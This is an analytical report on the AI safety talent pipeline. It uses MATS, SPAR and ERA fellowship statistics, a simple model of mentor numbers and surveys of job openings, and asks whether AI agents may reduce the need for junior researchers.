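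The MATS figures also give a rough idea of how many applicants the program turned away for lack of places. In summer 2026, MATS made no offer to 2,077 applicants. Mentors had ranked only the 63 on the waiting list. Another 330 had reached a test, an interview or other contact with a stream, but no stream ranked them. The 63 are a minimum, because a mentor with room for two fellows has little reason to rank 20 people. Still, to fill twice as many places with the same mentors, MATS would have had to accept people its mentors had considered but not ranked.

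*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, even though many have acceptance rates below 3%. Most applicants may not meet the fellowships' standards, or the selectors may be too cautious.

### Why people do a second fellowship

Repeat fellowships are just as hard to interpret. Of the 647 people in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 (11.1%) did one afterwards, so 13 did both. Clay chose nine programmes that ought to lead straight to a job, and thought it rather inefficient that so many people went on to another fellowship.

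The obvious explanation is that they couldn't find work. A commenter suggested a more positive explanation, that a fellowship gives people money and a mentor while they change careers, and that this change takes some people three months and others six.

The differences between programmes fit the commenter's explanation fairly well. Among ERA alumni, 20.2% did another fellowship afterwards and 9.5% had done one before, compared with 6.9% and 15.1% among MATS alumni. This looks more like people progressing to more advanced programmes than repeating fellowships at the same level. But MATS also keeps about three-quarters of its fellows for an extension of at least six months, giving them extra time that ERA fellows might have to find elsewhere. MATS fellows may also be better at getting the few jobs that exist.

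The 11.1% is probably too low, because Clay's data include current participants, who have had no chance to do another fellowship yet, and because people are less likely to list the less selective programmes on LinkedIn. It also isn't specific to alignment, since 13 people did both GovAI and ERA on the governance side, as many as did both MATS and SPAR. Finding out whether jobs are the problem would require asking people who did a second fellowship whether they had applied for any jobs before taking it.

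### A simple model of supervision

Training more people also takes more supervisors, and today's trainees are the main source of them. The numbers in this model are only illustrative. Let M be the number of mentors, k the number of trainees each takes in a year, p the share of trainees who later become mentors, and q the share of mentors who stop each year. If trainees can start mentoring the year after their training, the number of mentors next year is

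M × (1 + kp − q).

A programme with 100 mentors who each take two trainees a year trains 200 people annually. If 5% of those trainees become mentors and 10% of the existing mentors stop each year, the programme gains and loses ten mentors a year and stays the same size.

| Change to the starting case | New mentors in year 1 | Mentors who stop in year 1 | Mentors after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 100 |
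| Twice as many applicants | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Half as many mentors stop | 10 | 5 | 128 |
| Each mentor takes four trainees | 20 | 10 | 161 |
| 10% of trainees become mentors | 20 | 10 | 161 |
| Four trainees each, but only 2.5% become mentors | 10 | 10 | 100 |

The number of mentors grows only if kp, the number of future mentors that each mentor produces in a year, is higher than q. Doubling k, the number of trainees per mentor, helps as much as doubling p, each trainee's chance of becoming a mentor, provided the trainees learn as much. But a mentor with four trainees has half as much time for each as a mentor with two. If that halves their chance of becoming mentors, the programme produces no more mentors, but many more people looking for jobs. More applicants make no difference unless they are better than the current ones.

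In the model, the number of mentors also grows more slowly when trainees take longer to become mentors. With kp at 0.2 and q at 0.1, it grows by 10% a year if trainees are ready to mentor after one year. If they need five years, which is Gleave's estimate for a research lead, long-run growth falls to about 6% a year, and the number of mentors takes 12 years to double instead of seven.

### Plenty of volunteers, but few supervisors

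Surprisingly many people want to be mentors. For its winter 2024–25 round, MATS received 87 mentor applications. The applicants wanted about 223 fellows in total, but MATS planned to take 80. It accepted 38 mentors, mostly those its advisers rated at least seven out of ten, plus some with lower scores to widen the range of research. For the next round, 115 people applied to mentor.

This seems to contradict the employers who told MATS that they had too few people to supervise juniors. Part of the explanation is that not everyone who volunteers to supervise would be good at it. MATS also ended up with 77 fellows instead of 80, partly because some of the mentors it wanted took fewer fellows than it offered them. The most popular mentors can be short of time even when others are available.

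Mentoring a fellow is a much smaller commitment than hiring someone. A mentor spends an hour or two a week for three months, gets help with a project and pays no salary, while an employer has to supervise a junior researcher for years. The same senior people often do both, so mentoring fellows may leave them less time for new staff.

SPAR has found mentors even faster. It offered 46 projects in spring 2025, more than 80 that autumn and more than 130 in spring 2026. Because SPAR accepts fairly junior mentors, a trainee can become one quite soon. In the model, that raises p and shortens the wait. But someone who can guide a part-time project after one fellowship isn't necessarily ready to run a team, and employers say they are short of people ready to do that.

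### Which jobs are open

*AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) collected all 69 open jobs from the public hiring feeds of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Four of the jobs (about 6%) were open to people at the start of their careers, meaning that the title included a word such as "intern" or "fellow" or the advert asked for at most two years' experience. Another 46% had senior titles such as director or chief of staff. Only 11 adverts gave a minimum number of years' experience, and the median minimum was four.

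Eight organisations on one day is a small sample, and many of the other job titles did not indicate seniority. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) found that most AI vacancies on its board were for junior or mid-career people, and that these had also grown the most. This conflicts less with the small sample than it seems to, because "junior" there means one to four years of experience, and 80,000 Hours also found fewer jobs for people with less. A fellow who has a PhD or has worked as an engineer could apply for many of the junior jobs, but a new graduate with one good thesis would struggle to find a suitable job in either set of vacancies.

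Both sources probably miss a lot of senior jobs, since employers often fill these through people they know. A count of vacancies also doesn't measure how hard they are to fill, because an advert that attracts 50 excellent candidates counts the same as one that attracts none.

In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 people running AI organisations said they couldn't find enough chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. Several thought that a talented person, or one with one to three years of relevant experience, needed only a short course or fellowship to get hired, but they said this didn't apply to technical research.

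BlueDot asked hiring managers a similar question for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The managers mainly wanted people who could lead work without much supervision and who cared about the risks. BlueDot recommends its own free course to people who lack background in the field, so it has an interest in the answer. But MATS's interviewees, who had little time to train anyone, wanted much the same kind of person.

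Headcount limits and a shortage of grantmakers also keep some jobs from being created. A few larger organisations told MATS that they had room for more people but couldn't hire them because of internal limits on headcount. Smaller ones depend on grants, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety. Together they give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but they pass up promising projects because they have no time to assess them. The review predicted that a stock-market flotation of Anthropic would bring in much more money. Without more grantmakers, some of that money could take a long time to fund new jobs.

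Grantmaking may be one of the better options for junior people, since funders have often hired them straight after their studies. Operations jobs are harder to get than the shortage of operations staff suggests. Many attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom the employer considers suitable. From outside, this shortage therefore looks much like a surplus of researchers, because both involve many applicants and very few offers.

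### Whether AI agents are replacing junior researchers

At the end of 2025, the organisations MATS interviewed still mostly wanted Iterators, who run many experiments quickly on someone else's research agenda. But they expected to need fewer juniors for this kind of technical work within two to five years, as AI took over more of it. Most of the technical organisations thought Connectors, who start new lines of research, would become more valuable within two years.

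These are forecasts, and even the earliest date for the fall in junior jobs is about a year away. When a reader asked how well MATS's 2024 predictions had held up, MATS hadn't formally checked, though its interviewer thought that the types of researcher still made sense and that the emphasis was shifting.

No count of vacancies yet shows that AI has reduced the demand for junior alignment researchers. The June snapshot found very few jobs for beginners, but there are no earlier figures for comparison, and the field may never have had many. 80,000 Hours found that junior jobs were growing, but that was in early 2025, before today's coding agents. Repeating the snapshot with the same eight organisations every few months would take little work and would help to settle the question.

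If the forecasts are right, agents could reduce training as well as jobs. Many researchers learn which ideas are worth testing by running experiments for someone senior. An organisation that gives those experiments to an agent saves money now but trains fewer future leads, which lowers p in the model. Agents could also raise p, since a student who can test five of her own ideas in a month gets far more practice at judging them than one who spends the month debugging code. That benefit depends largely on whether her supervisor lets her choose the ideas.
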